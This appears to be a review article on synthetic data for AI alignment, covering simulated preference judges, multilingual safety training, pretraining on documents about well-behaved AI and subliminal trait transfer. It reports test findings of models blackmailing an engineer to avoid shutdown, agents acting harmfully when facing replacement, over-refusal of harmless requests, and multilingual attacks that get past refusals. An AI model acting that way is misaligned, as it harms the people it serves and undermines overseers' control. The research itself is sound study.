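Adding judges, real or simulated, can't help if none of the answers they choose from is the one they want. If the chatbot gives a grieving user only secular answers, a religious judge can't express a preference for a religious one.

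Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering them answers written to reflect different values, and asked 21 language models the same questions. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were so similar that they matched only 41% of people's positions. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values.

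Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. The researchers then tested whether models could learn particular values from PRISM's prompts. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers barely changed the models, but models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions on the intended value about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the test shows that models can learn a preference from varied answers, but not that real people would prefer the trained models.

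The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, in which real people choose between synthetic answers. The model only has to produce an answer that some people might want, which is much easier than estimating how many members of a group want it.

### Three ways to build a simulated judge

Other projects also simulate the choice. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, and Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, each generated hundreds of thousands of synthetic preferences or more. They differ in how much they drew on real people:

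| | Source of the simulated people | What the researchers trained | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | US census records, with personalities and habits added | No model; they compared ways of prompting | 80 people imitating the personas |
| Singh and colleagues | 1,500 descriptions built from age, gender and location | A small model that adapts to each user's choices | 50 people judging answers to suit themselves |
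| Agarwal and colleagues | Survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries | A separate model for each of five countries | 176 people judging what is typical of their country |

The PERSONA dataset contains 317,200 pairs of answers for 1,586 simulated Americans. GPT-4 answered each question without being given the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona. The dataset labels the rewritten answer as preferred. A model playing the persona also chose that answer 96% of the time, but this only compares one model's simulation of a person with a similar simulation.

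The human check has a related weakness, because the participants didn't belong to the groups they judged for. They read a persona's description and imitated that persona, and GPT-4's choices mostly showed substantial agreement with theirs. Wang and colleagues found that models often portray a group as outsiders imagine it, so this agreement may reflect a shared stereotype.

Singh and colleagues came closer to a real test by training a model entirely on synthetic users and then testing it with 50 real people. The model learns to infer what a user wants from a handful of that user's choices. Participants made a few choices, then judged new answers. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on the same varied answers without personalisation 72% of the time. Synthetic preferences can therefore teach a skill that carries over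 to real users, at least when those users supply their own preferences after training.

But the researchers deliberately left out questions about values and used topics such as travel, where groups' interests are less likely to conflict. They also made the synthetic users more consistent than real people probably are. When a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description. This reduced the uncertainty in the choices from about that of a 2-to-1 split to about that of a 97-to-3 split.

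Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn each person's answers to a large international values survey into everyday dilemmas, with one response that fitted the person's views and one that didn't. This is external augmentation with information from the target population itself. The synthetic preferences kept much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using their survey answers, and 78% of the time using the synthetic preferences.

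Training a model on these preferences brought its answers closer to an independent profile of each country's culture, cutting the average error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. In a direct comparison for India, preferences based on survey answers cut the error by 18%, compared with 7% for preferences based on invented personas. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the real opinions.

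The human results were more mixed. Judges chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the questions on which the models differed most, and the judges were mostly young and male. The judges also rated how typical the answers were, not which they preferred, and a woman in India may recognise an answer as typical of her country but not want it from a chatbot.

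Training also removed much of the variety that the dataset had preserved. The models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred answers directly, kept 30%. Faithful synthetic data are therefore not enough if the training method averages out the differences between countries.

*Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35% explicitly discussed whether the personas were representative.

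### How simulated judges differ from real ones

The most direct comparison is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models and rank them without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using the person's background and self-described values.

The simulated participants put the models in nearly the same overall order as the real participants did, but they were much worse at matching individual preferences. After reading a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After holding its own conversations in the person's place, it did so 32% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

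Simulated judges can therefore be good enough to compare models for a whole population without showing what a particular person or group prefers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a model can match the overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting particular groups.

The order in which GPT-4o saw the models also strongly influenced its rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time, whereas people showed only a slight preference for the last. Some subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK, came up only in the human conversations. Preference data generated this way could therefore be sparsest on the questions that divide groups.

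The direction of a simulated judge's error is harder to predict than the 30% example suggests. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 language models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, and compared the ratings with those of real people from different groups. Without a demographic profile, the models trained to follow instructions gave ratings closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Telling these models to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of Black raters on average, mostly on offensiveness.

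These models exaggerated the differences between groups instead of leaning towards the majority. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters judged comments 0.05 more offensive than the average rater, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were nearly average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.04. Versions of the models without instruction training moved closer, on average, to each group's ratings when given that group's profile.

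If simulated preference judges exaggerate in the same way, balancing can overcorrect. Suppose everyone in the majority prefers X, while 60% of the minority prefer Y and 40% prefer X. If all the simulated minority members choose Y, the balanced dataset shows no overall preference, although equal numbers of real judges from the two groups would favour X by 70% to 30%. This is an extrapolation, because Occhipinti and colleagues measured ratings of single texts, not choices between two answers.

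Some findings from other fields apply to preference data more clearly than others. The proof that bootstrapped augmentation adds no information applies directly to a simulator fitted only to a group's existing judgements. Survey research found that simulation flattens groups, and Kirk and colleagues found something similar in chatbot conversations, where simulated users differed from one another much less than real users did. The evidence of model collapse comes from other kinds of text and from images, and none of these preference experiments trained judges on earlier judges' choices.

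### Separate reward models and the worst-off group

A single reward can't represent two groups that want opposite answers, however good the data are. One alternative is to train a reward model for each group. In the example, the majority's model would favour X and the minority's would favour Y. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that developers usually group judges by demographics or by patterns in their choices.

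The chatbot then needs a way to select the right reward model for each user, and guessing from a person's background invites stereotyping. Each group must also supply enough judgements to train its own model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tries to make better use of scarce judgements from one country. It uses a general reward model to discard comparisons on which the country agrees with everyone else, and gives less weight to those where the disagreement is very large, to keep the country's model from becoming too biased. But the largest disagreements may matter most to the group, and reducing their weight biases the method towards the majority.

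Another approach keeps one model but trains it for the group that it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[r_g],$$

where $\pi$ is the language model and $r_g$ is the reward according to group $g$. If the model can give only X or Y and doesn't know who is asking, the solution is to give each answer half the time. The minority then gets its preferred answer 50% of the time instead of never. Across a population that is 90% majority, the share of users who get what they want falls from 90% to 50%.

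This is a trade-off rather than levelling down, because the minority gains. A third answer could do better, such as one that acknowledges the loss and asks whether faith is a source of comfort, but training can reinforce that answer only if the model sometimes produces it. The method also protects a group only to the extent that the group's reward model is accurate. If simulated people supplied the group's judgements, training will serve their preferences, which may differ from those of the real group.

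Ding and colleagues apply a related idea to the collection of judgements. A model predicts every choice, and the developer can afford to ask people about only 20% of them. The method gives each possible question a priority of roughly

$$s \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

where $s$ is the expected error of the model's prediction, $w_i$ is the weight given to person $i$, and $U_i$ measures how accurately the dataset represents that person, with 1 for perfect. The developer chooses $\rho$, and lower values favour people whom the data represent badly. With $\rho = -5$, a question counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

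Training on the resulting mixture closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average prediction accuracy between using only predicted choices and using only true ones. The best rival method closed 50% to 59%. But the whole gap appears to have been only about 1 to 3 percentage points, judging by the differences between the methods.

When the researchers doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the people, without giving extra priority to badly represented people, the accuracy of that group's data rose by 9 to 10 points. But more than a third of the questions went to that group, and the data became less accurate for the worst-represented people overall. The "human" answers in the training experiments came from simulated users that Singh and colleagues had built, so these trade-offs concern synthetic people. Thirteen real raters judged some of the trained models' answers, but they judged whether an answer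 suited a persona rather than the raters themselves.

### Personalisation

Personalisation avoids sorting people into groups by learning from each user's own choices. The PRISM-X experiment is the strongest test of it, because the people who had supplied the training data also judged the models. The table shows how often participants chose each model's first answer:

| Model | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
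| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Model given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on data from a varied group of real people, and adapting to the individual added little. Describing the user to the model made the results worse, partly because the model then gave shorter answers and people liked longer ones. The researchers used small models, and descriptions may work better with stronger ones. The results are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether the least represented groups gained as much as the rest.

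Personalisation also has drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues found that both fine-tuned models flattered users more and tried harder to befriend them. People rewarded this in short conversations, but it may not be good for them over months. Participants were also more comfortable with a chatbot that learned from preferences they had stated (74 on a scale of 0 to 100) than with one that inferred preferences from things like demographics (53). Simulating a user's preferences from their group membership is closer to inferring them from demographics.

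### Public input on principles

Developers can ask the public what rules a model should follow, rather than asking people to choose between answers. Collective Constitutional AI does this by drawing the principles for AI feedback from public deliberation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as mathematics. This doesn't show that members of missing groups preferred the model's answers. A model judge also has to apply the principles, so its own leanings can still affect the feedback.

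A small group can be outvoted on principles as easily as on answers. The PRISM survey suggests this would matter most for principles about whether a chatbot should reflect its user's values. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across the scale. The public could probably agree on a rule against false statements, but would have more trouble agreeing on whether the grieving user should get an answer that reflects their faith.

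## Synthetic alignment data for rare situations and less-used languages

A chatbot that refuses to help with a crime when asked in English may still help when asked in Latvian. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model from Meta, with harmful requests in 12 European languages. The model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests and 35% of the Latvian ones. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse such requests, so the problem is too few training examples of that behaviour in a particular language or kind of situation, rather than conflicting preferences.

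### Why the examples are in English and about common requests

Alignment data come mostly from people who work in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were in English only. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of public safety datasets, attributes the imbalance partly to who publishes the datasets. Paying native speakers to write dangerous requests is slow and expensive, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) notes that language models often refuse to translate such requests.

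The examples also cluster in everyday situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In later tests, the model worked as an agent with access to a company's email, and when it learned that an engineer was about to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the safety training. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on the way AIs behave in the text it first learned from, much of it science fiction.

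When alignment data has too few examples of rare situations or less-used languages, developers translate English examples or have a language model write new material. The new material can be requests with answers, or documents that describe how an AI behaves.

### Translated, adapted and native text

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known human-written alternative to synthetic data. According to *Aya Model* (2024), which used the data for training, 2,997 people from 110 countries took part over a year. Native speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 requests with answers. That averages about 3,100 per language, which is small for training a chatbot.

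Machine translation is much cheaper, but a translated request about Thanksgiving is still about Thanksgiving. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, translated 10,000 English requests into each of 12 languages, then had a language model improve them. One version only made the wording more natural. In German, for example, "Thanksgiving" became "Erntedankfest", and the answer then listed typical German dishes. Another version also adapted the content to local culture, for instance by asking about Christmas instead. The same model answered each set of requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on each set of answers:

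| Requests used in training | General knowledge | Preferred to the translation-only model, difficult requests | Preferred, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | – | – |
| Natural wording | 53.1% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Adapted to the culture | 57.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

An automatic judge made most of these comparisons, though people confirmed the gains in creative writing for some languages. None of the versions used requests written by native speakers, so the experiment shows that adaptation improves on translation but not how close it comes to native writing.

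Other experiments suggest that a difference remains between native and translated training text. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), models trained on native Norwegian text completed idioms and answered Norwegian broadcasters' quiz questions better than models trained on translated text. The paper still recommends using translations alongside native text, because strict quality filters would leave very little native text in less-used languages. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) found that smaller models often favour Swedish that sounds translated over idiomatic Swedish. Translated training examples can strengthen this tendency, according to research cited in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). On safety training, the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites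 a project in which naively translated data lowered performance.

Developers may not know whether their text is native or translated. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and traced some supposedly native text to machine translation from English. It found no native examples about self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A single pipeline can also work less well for the language with less available text. One project had put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps, but only the Swahili translations of its policy material met its own quality standard.

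### Harmful answers and false refusals

A few examples written by native speakers can seed a larger synthetic set. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, had native speakers of eight languages write about 900 harmful requests per language and mark each as globally harmful or as harmful in a way that takes local knowledge to recognise. One Filipino example asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't be educated. The researchers took 100 requests per language, had a model rephrase them into many more, generated two answers to each, and had GPT-4 choose the better one.

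These 5,457 synthetic examples made up 15% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. Across six languages, its harmful answers to a common set of translated requests fell by 55%. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's on 71% of ordinary requests, so the model hadn't become safer by being less useful. On requests written by native speakers, harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi, but by only 32% in French, where locally specific harms increased.

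Training in English alone sometimes works surprisingly well. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated harmful requests and refusals in each of their 12 languages and trained two Llama models that initially had little resistance to harmful requests. For the 70-billion-parameter model, harmful answers in the six less-resourced languages fell to 0.8% after training in all 12 languages and to 9.1% after training in English alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fell to 6.0% with all 12 languages and 3.3% with English alone. The 12-language set also contained 12 times as many examples, so the larger model's better result with that set may partly reflect the amount of data.

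A model can give few harmful answers simply because it refuses too many requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both harmful answers and excessive refusals, using a method that also gets around refusals by the model generating the data. They replaced the dangerous words in an English request with labelled blanks, translated the remaining text, and filled the blanks in the target language. They used dangerous words to make a harmful request, innocent words to make a harmless version of it, and names of local groups or events to make a version specific to the culture. They produced more than a million requests in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones.

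They then fine-tuned several public models on refusals and helpful answers, followed by preference training on the models' own answers. The table shows each rate before and after:

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless twins | Refusals on OR-Bench, an outside test | Correct on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
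| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Harmful answers became much rarer in all three models, and the improvement was nearly as large in languages left out of the training. The side effects varied by model, but all three got worse at maths, and Olmo refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before.

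The models did become safer, but probably by less than the pipeline's own test suggests. The harmful requests and harmless twins in the table came from the same pipeline as the training data, though from different English originals. Llama's false refusals hardly changed on these twins but rose by 20 points on OR-Bench. Part of that rise may be justified, because an automatic judge rated about a fifth of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless requests as harmful. On the requests that native speakers had written for Aakanksha and colleagues, harmful answers also fell, but only from 0.7–2.1% to 0.1–0.5%. Apertus and Llama did slightly worse on a multilingual test of toxic language.

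### Errors that native speakers found

Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers check some of GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's answers harmful and 14.4% of the trained model's. The native speakers rated 56.7% and 30.5% harmful. The share of harmful answers fell by about half in both sets of ratings, but the native speakers judged about twice as many of the trained model's answers harmful as GPT-4 did.

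GPT-4 agreed with the native speakers on 80% of the trained model's answers, which the researchers describe as high agreement. But calling every answer harmless would have matched the native speakers' judgments 70% of the time. If the percentages all describe the same answers, GPT-4 caught only about 40% of those that the native speakers considered harmful.

Models can also be trained on wrong labels. In Neuwinger and colleagues' study, native or fluent speakers with safety expertise rated the synthetic requests as natural (4.4 out of 5) and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful to them. Some of the refusals counted as false in the table may therefore be correct, and the training may have taught models to answer requests that speakers of the language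 would want refused. Each language had only one or two raters, so these figures are rough.

Automatic judges are especially likely to miss what a word or setting suggests to local readers. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers marked errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice written by language models for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. No model judge found more than 48% of the errors that people found. One story used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesians associate the scent with funerals. Errors of this kind, which take an understanding of context or tone to notice, made up 47% of the errors people found, but 24% and 39% of those found by the two model judges that reviewed the same texts. The judges did better when given a list of error types with examples.

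Models are also vulnerable in longer conversations. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of attacks in Swahili. By 2026, developers had largely fixed the weakness to single translated requests, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time in less-resourced languages. Such conversations are rare in the training data because both the language and the situation are uncommon.

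### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

To cover rare situations, developers can add training documents about AI systems that handle them well. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic text amounting to about 1% of the training data. It included news articles, research papers and stories in which AIs faced choices such as whether to deceive their developers or resist being shut down.

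The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options in a scenario, one of them misaligned (deceptive or power-seeking, for example). The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as a chatbot:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
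|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about aligned AI helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The benefit persisted after the models were later trained as chatbots. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of initial training worked nearly as well.

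This improvement came with a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average performance on seven ability tests. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were included throughout training. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of unsafe data starts to misbehave more broadly.

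Tice and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its training text how an AI is expected to act, then acts that way. But after chatbot training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Exposure to the topic may make later safety training more effective, whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly.

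### Tests that resemble the training data

Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 aligned documents for each of 2,671 test questions, so a model could score well by recognising the scenario. Scores also improved on questions without such documents, which is evidence against simple memorisation. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same worries. Scores improved much less when the researchers used fictional stories about good AIs in other settings. They acknowledge that the similarity between the documents and the test may be the main reason for the difference.

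Anthropic found that a model can do well on tests that resemble its training data and still misbehave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like their own tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never committed blackmail when tested for it. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

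Data that looked less like the test worked better. In one set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set of 3 million tokens lowered misbehaviour as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large, and it produced a model that did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the writing also mattered. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

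Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that followed them. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories didn't target blackmail. Stories worked better here than for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because Anthropic's models were more capable or because the stories narrated the AI's reasons. The improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objects that this training also targeted harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the effect would survive training for other abilities. Anthropic has used these methods in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but those models changed in other ways too.

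Documents may help because a few examples of good behaviour don't reveal the reason for it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project supported by Anthropic, demonstrated this by training two copies of a model on identical conversations that favoured certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

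Li and colleagues applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced. Training on documents and then on example conversations cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With many more of these conversations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents. The conversations looked quite unlike the test, but the principles in the documents dealt with self-preservation, which is what the test measures. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would work in situations that nobody thought to write principles for.

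### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Checking synthetic data for harmful content may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though nothing in that output refers to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct the teacher to love wolves, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

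In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from Alibaba, a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The numbers can pass on the preference because a teacher that favours wolves occasionally picks a different digit from one that doesn't. A student that started as the same model can apparently learn to match those digits by shifting towards the same preference.

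This doesn't seem to work with a different starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another public model, for three animals. Qwen named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 2.6% afterward, and the other results showed no clear transfer either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a shared starting model as a condition of the original finding.

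The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Training adjusts only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred when the researchers trained all the weights. The share of answers mentioning wolves also fell from 50% to 13% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service's method isn't public, so developers can't assume their own set-up is immune.

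A filter for harmful or biased text can't remove a trait carried by a few digits. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested filters that estimate how much each training example contributes to the trait. Removing 10% of the examples sometimes helped substantially. Removing only the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree usually worked better. But a developer needs a comparison teacher without the trait to find those tokens, and so has to know which trait to look for.

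Keeping a record of which model wrote the data is more practical. Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch on documents from several other developers' models, so traits are unlikely to have passed through hidden signals there. Such transfer was more plausible with Anthropic's advice data, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers under a temporary instruction and Anthropic then trained the same model on them without the instruction. Any hidden signal would probably have carried the good behaviour that the instruction was meant to produce. The risk is greater for a less-used language if one model writes nearly all of its examples and a copy of that model learns from them, since native speakers who review the text could correct its idioms but would not see the signal. A developer can also examine the trained model instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies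 acquired traits from the LoRA correction, without access to the training examples.
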